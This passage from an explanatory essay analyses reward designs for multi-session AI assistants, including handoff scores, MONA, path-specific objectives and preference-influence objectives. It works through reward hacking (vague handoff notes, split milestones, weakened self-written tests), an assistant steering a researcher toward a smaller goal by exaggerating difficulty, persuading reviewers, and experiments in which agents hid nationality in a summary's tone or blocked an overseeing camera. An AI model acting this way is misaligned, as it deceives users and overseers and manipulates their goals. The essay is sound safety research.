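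Several simplifications make the simulated notes easier to score than Monday's. Each session is a new problem, so the note never has to cover unfinished work. The users' preferences never change, so a note that is right after one session stays right. Mehri and colleagues also left coding out of the benchmark because the simulated users didn't behave reliably on harder tasks of that kind.

They did include coding in a study with 19 people, who had three sessions with a standard assistant and three with one that had memory. Some participants did only coding, while others did a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding. By the third session, the median conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without it for coding, and 4 with memory and 8 without it for the mixture. Participants found the memory less helpful when the type of task changed, and they still got better results by repeating a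 preference. The study supports giving assistants memory, but it didn't compare the assistant's notes with and without the checkpoint reward. Participants also followed preferences adopted for the study, so their wishes had little room to develop.

### Gaming the subgoals

Subgoals that are easy to check may matter little. Suppose the checker gives a handoff 0.9 if the note has a heading for each of the five things it should pass on. The assistant can do quick work and put a vague sentence under each heading. At w = 0.5 it scores 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.45, more than the 1.25 for real documentation, although the project is still worth only 1.8. A stricter check could run the tests that the note mentions, or have a second assistant resume the work from the note and count the steps it needs. The second option takes more work, but a vague note won't help the second assistant much.

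In a milder case, MiRA reduced the share of runs in which the agent got stuck partway from about 33% before reinforcement learning to about 21%, but the share in which it stopped and gave a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang, Gooding and colleagues say the model that judged success often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not the details of its answer. Wrong answers became more common in all their trained agents, so subgoal rewards weren't the only cause.

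The assistant can also collect more reward by splitting a milestone. If each completed plan item earns 0.1 and the assistant writes the plan, it can divide "load the data" into ten items and earn 1.0 instead of 0.1. Potential-based shaping limits the total but doesn't solve the problem under a session cut. Suppose Φ is the fraction of plan items completed, and a three-day plan has one item for each day. Finishing Monday's work brings Φ to 1/3. If the assistant splits Monday's item into ten, the plan has twelve items, and the same work brings Φ to 10/12. The developer can prevent this by fixing the items and their weights before the work starts. MiRA's agent couldn't split its subgoals because a separate model wrote them.

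A fixed plan causes problems when the plan is bad. Even in MiRA's web tasks, where the goal never changed, only about 60% of successful runs completed every subgoal. The share of subgoals completed was still a good guide to success, but a rule requiring all of them would have rejected about 40% of the successful runs.

In the researcher's project, a fixed plan can also discourage the assistant from looking for problems. Suppose there is an even chance that the survey can't support the planned analysis. If it can, the later sessions earn 1.8. If it can't, they earn 1.4 if the researcher finds out on Monday and changes the plan, but only 0.4 if the researcher finds out on Wednesday. Checking on Monday therefore raises the average later reward from 1.1 to 1.6.

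A checker that measures progress on the original plan might give 0.9 if the plan looks fine and 0.3 if the assistant has just shown that it won't work. Checking the plan then lowers the average handoff score from 0.9 to 0.6, so the assistant learns not to check. An accurate estimate of later reward would encourage checking. It would be 1.1 if the assistant hadn't checked, 1.8 if the check went well and 1.4 if it exposed the flaw, so checking would earn more even when it exposed the flaw.

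The checkpoint therefore has to allow for changes to the plan. But an assistant that can change the plan on its own could drop the difficult parts and earn the full reward for an easier project, so the developer also has to decide who must approve changes.

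## Whether checkpoint rewards can avoid paying for goal shaping

A developer who rewards Monday evening's handoff has to decide what makes one handoff better than another. The natural criterion, higher ratings on Tuesday and Wednesday, also rewards steering, because a checkpoint score that exactly predicts those ratings reflects how easy a steered researcher is to please. Like an accurate continuation value, such a score brings steering's total to 2.8 and documentation's to 2.6, so the assistant learns to steer even though no later reward crosses the session boundary.

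The same thing happens in any project, because Monday's rating plus an exact forecast always equals the project return. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result. An agent that looks only one step ahead, but receives a perfect forecast of what the best policy would go on to earn, chooses the policy that is best over the whole task. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a short horizon need not reduce performance. But it also means that a perfect forecast of ratings does not protect a user whose goals can change.

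To avoid rewarding goal shaping, the developer has to change whose goals the score uses. Making the critic's forecast worse doesn't help by itself. Even if the critic halves every difference between Monday evenings, steering still scores 0.1 higher than documentation. Hiding the conversation from the critic may not help either, because a critic that learns from past projects can learn that small, simple tools tend to get high ratings, without any information about why the users wanted so little.

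### Separating progress from a change of goal

Let θ stand for the researcher's goals on Monday morning and θ′ for their goals on Monday evening. The work goes from state s to state s′ over the same day, and Φ_θ(s) is the score of the work in state s, judged by goals θ. A score that follows the researcher's current goals changes by Φ_θ′(s′) − Φ_θ(s), which splits into two parts:

[Φ_θ(s′) − Φ_θ(s)] + [Φ_θ′(s′) − Φ_θ(s′)]

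The first bracket is progress under the old goal. The second is the gain from changing the goal while the work stays fixed. Suppose the empty folder scores 0 on Monday morning. After steering, the handoff scores 1.0 by the researcher's new goals but only 0.2 by the original brief, because it contains almost nothing towards the comparison of age groups. The 1.0 is therefore 0.2 for progress plus 0.8 for the researcher's change of mind. For documented work, the two parts are 0.9 and 0.

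With the handoff weight w = 0.5, the choice of goals decides which approach wins.

| Monday's approach | Monday's rating | Handoff by current goals | Total | Handoff by original brief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| Documented | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| Steering | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

Adjusting the weight w can't replace choosing which goals the checker uses. Documentation and steering get the same rating on Monday, so at any positive w, steering beats documentation if the checker uses the current goals and loses if it uses the original brief.

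The order of the split also matters. If a developer instead judged both the morning's and the evening's work by the new goals, all of steering's 1.0 would look like progress, because the empty folder scores 0 under either set of goals. Judging the whole day by one set of goals protects the researcher only if those goals predate the day's conversation.

The split also doesn't distinguish good advice from manipulation. If the assistant honestly reports that only nine people in the oldest group responded, and the researcher settles for averages, the two parts may again be 0.2 and 0.8. This assistant gets a reward of 0.90 when judged by the original brief, less than the 1.15 for quick work, so training would discourage it from reporting the problem.

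### Holding the assistant to the original brief

Scoring by the original brief resembles what Carroll and colleagues call the initial-reward objective, which judges every step by the person's first set of goals:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

The idea seems safe, since changing the person's goals can't change the standard. Carroll and colleagues argue that it fails in two ways.

Training an assistant on a person's initial preferences can lock in a mistaken goal. In one example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those first evaluations would encourage the patterns even if Charlie would later have come to question them. In another example, a robot and a person cook together in a video game, and the person comes to enjoy whichever task they do. If the person starts out caring only about serving plates, a robot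 that maximizes this first preference has a reason to stop them from ever handling an onion, in case they like it. Asking people again periodically may not help, because someone whose goals the system has locked in may repeat them.

The objective can also favour changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it and would give each further step a reward of −10. The best policy by his original goals is still to push him into poetry and keep him there, which changes his goals as a side effect of giving him the life he first wanted.

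Suppose the researcher's brief covers comparisons across twenty subgroups, but the researcher would rather stop after five. An assistant scored only against the brief might play up the shame of leaving a project unfinished to keep them going.

A checkpoint reward limits this problem more than the full initial-reward objective does. If the checker scores only the files, and credit stops on Monday evening, pressure on the researcher raises the reward only if it improves Monday's files. That can still happen, for example if anxiety makes the researcher stay late and settle more of the open decisions.

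Judging the work against a better-informed version of the original brief might avoid some of the lock-in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a developer could judge each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that deceiving them brings no gain. The checker would then consider what the researcher, as they were on Monday morning, would have wanted after learning the facts. Learning that only nine people responded might justify a smaller tool, but an exaggerated account of the statistics would not. Somebody still has to decide which beliefs are correct and what the researcher would have concluded from them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that current methods can reliably separate beliefs from preferences, and they think any attempt involves a value judgement.

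### Updating the brief between sessions

A simpler way to let people change their minds is to record the brief again each morning and judge that day's work by it. Carroll and colleagues examine a system that makes a new plan at every step, using the person's goals at that moment. The system improves on the original in that it stops pushing Derek once he dislikes being a poet. But it still pushes him into poetry initially, and if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, it keeps showing them to him.

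With a session cut, daily updates work fairly well in the researcher's project. The checker rates Monday's work against that morning's brief, so steering scores 0.90, which is lower than the score for not steering. On Tuesday, the assistant works towards whatever the researcher now wants, whether or not the change was wise, but Tuesday's high rating doesn't reinforce Monday's steering.

The incentive can return if the developer also adds up rewards across sessions. Suppose that documentation and steering both end the project with a handoff score of 1.0, judged by the brief then in force. The developer could count Tuesday's progress in either of two ways:

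- **From the score recorded on Monday evening.** After steering, this is 0.2, so the rise to 1.0 includes the 0.8 that came from the change of goal. Either approach earns 0.5 in handoff rewards over the project. The totals are 3.3 for steering and 3.1 for documentation.
- **From a new score of Monday's files under Tuesday's brief.** The 0.8 drops out, and steering earns only 0.1 in handoff rewards. The totals are 2.9 for steering and 3.1 for documentation.

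The second method protects the researcher in a three-session project, but not in a long one. Steering loses 0.4 once and gains 0.1 in ratings in every later session, so it breaks even in a project of five sessions and comes out ahead in any longer one. This pattern underlies Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons.

The brief also has to be written before the actions it is used to judge. In the example, the researcher decides on Monday what the tool should do, with the assistant's help, so the assistant may steer the goal before anyone has written a brief. A developer could use the researcher's opening message instead, but it may contain little more than "help me analyse this survey". The developer should also keep the brief somewhere the assistant can't edit, because otherwise the assistant could record the smaller goal.

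### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") for a broader problem than goal shaping. They wanted to prevent agents from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways the developer would reject, even when nobody can recognize the plans as bad.

In each situation sᵢ, training favours the action a that maximizes

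r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the later rewards instead. To implement MONA, Farquhar and colleagues split each attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and update the model as usual.

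This has the same form as a session cut with a checkpoint reward. MONA adds the rule that, for the second term, the overseer may predict consequences but not observe them. A critic trained on users' later ratings breaks this rule because it has learned from the outcomes of earlier steering. A reviewer who judges Monday's files against a brief follows the rule.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

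A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, so code that returned its input unchanged passed. The MONA agent earned a lower reward in training but did better on separate tests of good quality. The pattern held across ten training runs of each method.

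In the loan experiment, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions received a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent beat 0.4 without triggering the monitor by describing applicants of one nationality more negatively. The MONA agent reached roughly 0.4, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

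On a small grid, an agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

The first environment comes closest to steering. The agent makes its second step easier by weakening the tests used to grade it, much as the assistant makes Tuesday easier by shrinking the goal. MONA prevented this without anyone having to notice that the tests were weak. But none of the three environments includes a user who could change their mind.

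These results are better evidence for cutting off later rewards than for the value of approval. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, and the results stayed much the same. Only the box experiment varied the quality of the overseer's foresight. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, although at some horizon it still performed well without blocking the camera. The approval came from a policy that had already solved the task in the intended way, which no reviewer of a real project has.

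### When the step is a whole session

Farquhar and colleagues say that a step in MONA ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so each reply from the researcher during Monday's session begins a new step. They also describe a longer-horizon version that adds up the rewards from the next M steps and puts the approval at the end. A session cut with a handoff reward is close to this version, except that the session ends at a fixed time, while the M-step window moves forward with each action. Because moving windows overlap, a distant reward can affect an early action indirectly, through the actions in between. The fixed end has the advantage of preventing this within a single update, since sessions don't overlap.

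A horizon of one session still leaves enough time for steering. The assistant can exaggerate the difficulty in the morning, get the researcher's agreement by noon and finish the smaller tool by evening. MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but the handoff reward arrives the same day. Farquhar and colleagues state in their theorem that the agent still has an incentive to control its current approval, for example by making a human rater expect good results. They also list flattery within a single reply among the problems MONA can't solve.

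If the researcher gives the approval on Monday evening, the assistant has already persuaded the overseer, so steering scores 1.0. A separate reviewer who has the original brief is harder to persuade. Suppose this reviewer accepts the assistant's story with probability q, and scores the steered handoff 1.0 if so and 0.2 otherwise. Steering then averages 0.2 + 0.8q, which exceeds documentation's 0.9 only if q is above 7/8. If the steered researcher also rates Monday 0.1 higher, the threshold falls to 5/8. A reviewer can therefore miss many cases and the assistant will still score higher by documenting its work.

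These thresholds assume that the assistant doesn't get better at persuading the reviewer, but training gives it an incentive to. Carroll and colleagues point out that when a third party supplies the ratings, the system has a direct incentive to influence that person instead of the user. A reviewer who knows little about statistics might accept the same exaggeration that persuaded the researcher.

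Shorter steps would make each judgement easier. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For an assistant, this might be a single reply, such as the one in which it claimed that the comparison would take weeks, which a statistician could check in a few minutes. But the assistant would then learn less from what happens within a day. A test written in the morning would get no credit for catching a mistake in the afternoon unless the reviewer had foreseen that benefit.

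MONA has a similar drawback at every scale, because it gives no credit for a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. An unusual way of organizing Monday's code might save hours on Wednesday, but the assistant gets no credit for it if the reviewer can't see why it helps. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) advised developers not to train current systems with MONA, but to monitor them and correct bad rewards instead.

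Scoring answers by their delayed outcomes also conflicts with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a method that reduces flattery by showing raters the simulated results of an answer before they score it. But a score based on results can also reward plans that work by influencing those results, so MONA excludes results from its rewards, and a developer can't get the full benefit of both methods.

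### Asking a successor to continue

A developer could test a handoff instead of asking for an opinion of it. In a version of KC and Budathoki's takeover experiment, a second assistant that has never talked to the researcher would continue the project from Monday's files, Monday's note and the original brief. Monday's checkpoint reward would be the result's score against that brief, so the researcher's change of mind can't raise it.

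Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan environment. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent still learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model acted on it. Using a different model for the second step didn't remove the agent's incentive to influence that step.

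A handoff note could influence a successor in the same way. The assistant might write that a comparison of age groups is impossible, and a trusting successor might build only the averages. If the final check covers the comparison, as the original brief requires, leaving it out lowers the score. But the assistant gains if the check only runs the tests in Monday's folder, because the assistant wrote them. The loan experiment failed partly because its final reward favoured using nationality. The method can be only as good as the final check, so the developer should base that check on the brief, not on anything the assistant produced.

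The successor also can't ask the researcher anything, so a note that honestly leaves a decision open would score worse than one in which the assistant made the decision itself.

### Reviewing changes to the goal

Scoring work against the original brief can penalize the assistant for good advice to change the project, and scoring it against the current brief can reward bad advice. An independent reviewer could read the conversation and decide which brief applies. The checker would use the original brief unless the reviewer found that the assistant had given true reasons for the change and left out nothing important. The researcher could still change the project without permission, because the review would affect only the assistant's training reward.

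If an approved change receives the full score, honest advice about the nine responses would earn 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.30, more than the 1.25 for documented work on the original tool. The assistant would then learn to look for respectable reasons to make projects smaller.

The developer could cap the handoff score after an approved change at 0.9, the score for good work on the original goal. Honest advice would then earn 1.25, the same as documentation, so the assistant would have no reason to hide the nine responses or look for excuses to change the goal. The cap also makes the reviewer's mistakes less harmful. If the reviewer wrongly approves steering with probability q, steering's average handoff score is 0.2 + 0.7q, which stays below 0.9 unless the reviewer is fooled every time. The margin shrinks if steering also raises Monday's rating. In a real project, the developer would have to estimate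 what good work on the original goal would have scored, and too high an estimate would again reward shrinking the project.

### Removing the path through the user's mind

The remaining designs are meant to keep the long horizon and remove only the credit that comes from changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, marks some parts of a situation as "delicate", meaning that an agent should not use them as a means to an end, though its actions may still affect them. The method borrows from statistics, especially medical research, where analysts measure a treatment's effect through some causal pathways and leave out others.

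In principle, a path-specific objective could separate the effects that g₁R₃ combines. It would credit Monday's actions for their effect on Wednesday's rating through the saved work, but would replace the researcher's changed goals with the goals they would have had anyway. If those are the original goals, steering earns 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4 over the project and documentation earns 2.6, so the assistant would learn to document without needing a session cut.

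Nobody can observe how the original researcher would have rated Wednesday's tool, so the developer needs a model of that person. Removing the assistant's incentive to change the researcher's goals also doesn't give it a reason to avoid changing them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues note that the approach assumes accidental influence is mostly harmless, and that the 2022 paper's own simulation of a recommender system suggests it often isn't.

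Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and three of them address influence more directly than the original brief does.

The natural shifts objective weights each possible set of goals by the probability that the person would have reached it if the system had done nothing. Suppose that a researcher working alone would have settled for averages by Tuesday with probability p. A researcher who has settled for averages rates the small tool 1.0 and the full tool 0.7, while one with the original goals rates them 0.3 and 0.9. The small tool then scores higher only if p is above two thirds, which seems a sensible rule. But a researcher working alone might never have counted the responses, so p would be low and the objective would undervalue the assistant's honest advice. The objective also still favors pushing Derek into poetry.

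The **no influence** objective maximizes the ratings as they arrive, but allows only policies that leave the probabilities of the person's future goals exactly as they would have been without the assistant. This excludes both steering and good advice. In most of the paper's examples, only doing nothing satisfies the objective. An assistant that shows the researcher a first table of results is likely to violate it.

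Under **unanimous improvement**, a policy passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues consider this too cautious for many settings, because doing nothing is often the only policy that passes.

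This test may not be cautious enough for the researcher's project. If doing nothing is worth 0, steering passes the first condition because the original researcher values the steered project at 1.4. Steering also meets the second condition, because the changed researcher prefers the small tool to the full one. But that preference counts only because the assistant is able to change the researcher. A developer could raise the standard by comparing each option with honest, documented work instead of with doing nothing. Steering would then fail, since the original researcher values it at 1.4 and documented work at 2.6.

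Carroll and colleagues support their comparison with small constructed examples rather than data from people. They conclude that every objective they examined either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### Comparing the designs

A direct test would simulate projects of several sessions with users whose goals can change for good or bad reasons. The developer would train one copy of the assistant on each score, then count the projects each copy steered and the honest warnings it gave. MONA's experiments had no such users, and Williams and colleagues' experiments on manipulation had no handoffs.

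In the table, "arithmetic" marks a conclusion that follows from the invented ratings of the three-day project and has no experiment behind it.

| Design | Benefits of a long horizon recovered | Influence it still pays for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forecast of later ratings | All | All steering that raises ratings | Proof for an ideal forecast; arithmetic for steering |
| Handoff score, current goals | Documentation beats quick work | Steering, by 0.05 | Arithmetic |
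| Handoff score, original brief | Documentation wins; good advice loses | Pressure to stick to the first goal | Arithmetic; constructed examples of lock-in and of Derek |
| Brief updated daily, with session cut | Documentation wins; later sessions follow new goals | Influence before the brief is recorded | Arithmetic |
| Brief updated daily, rewards summed | All | Steering, at once or in longer projects, depending on the bookkeeping | Arithmetic; a theorem about a similar case |
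| MONA with an outside overseer | Whatever the overseer can foresee | Persuading the overseer within a step | Three experiments, none with users |
| Successor continues from the original brief | What the successor can use | Misleading the successor, if the final check is weak | Arithmetic; one loan experiment in which a similar method failed |
| Reviewed goal changes with a cap | Documentation and honest advice tie | Misleading the reviewer, if steering also raises Monday's rating | Arithmetic |
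| Path-specific or natural-shift objective | Most, given a good model of the user | Side effects; pushing people like Derek | Constructed examples and a simulation |
| No influence allowed | Little, since most useful work informs the user | None, if the developer can enforce it | Constructed examples |
| Unanimous improvement over doing nothing | Most in the example, but often none | Steering that still beats doing nothing | Constructed examples; arithmetic for steering |
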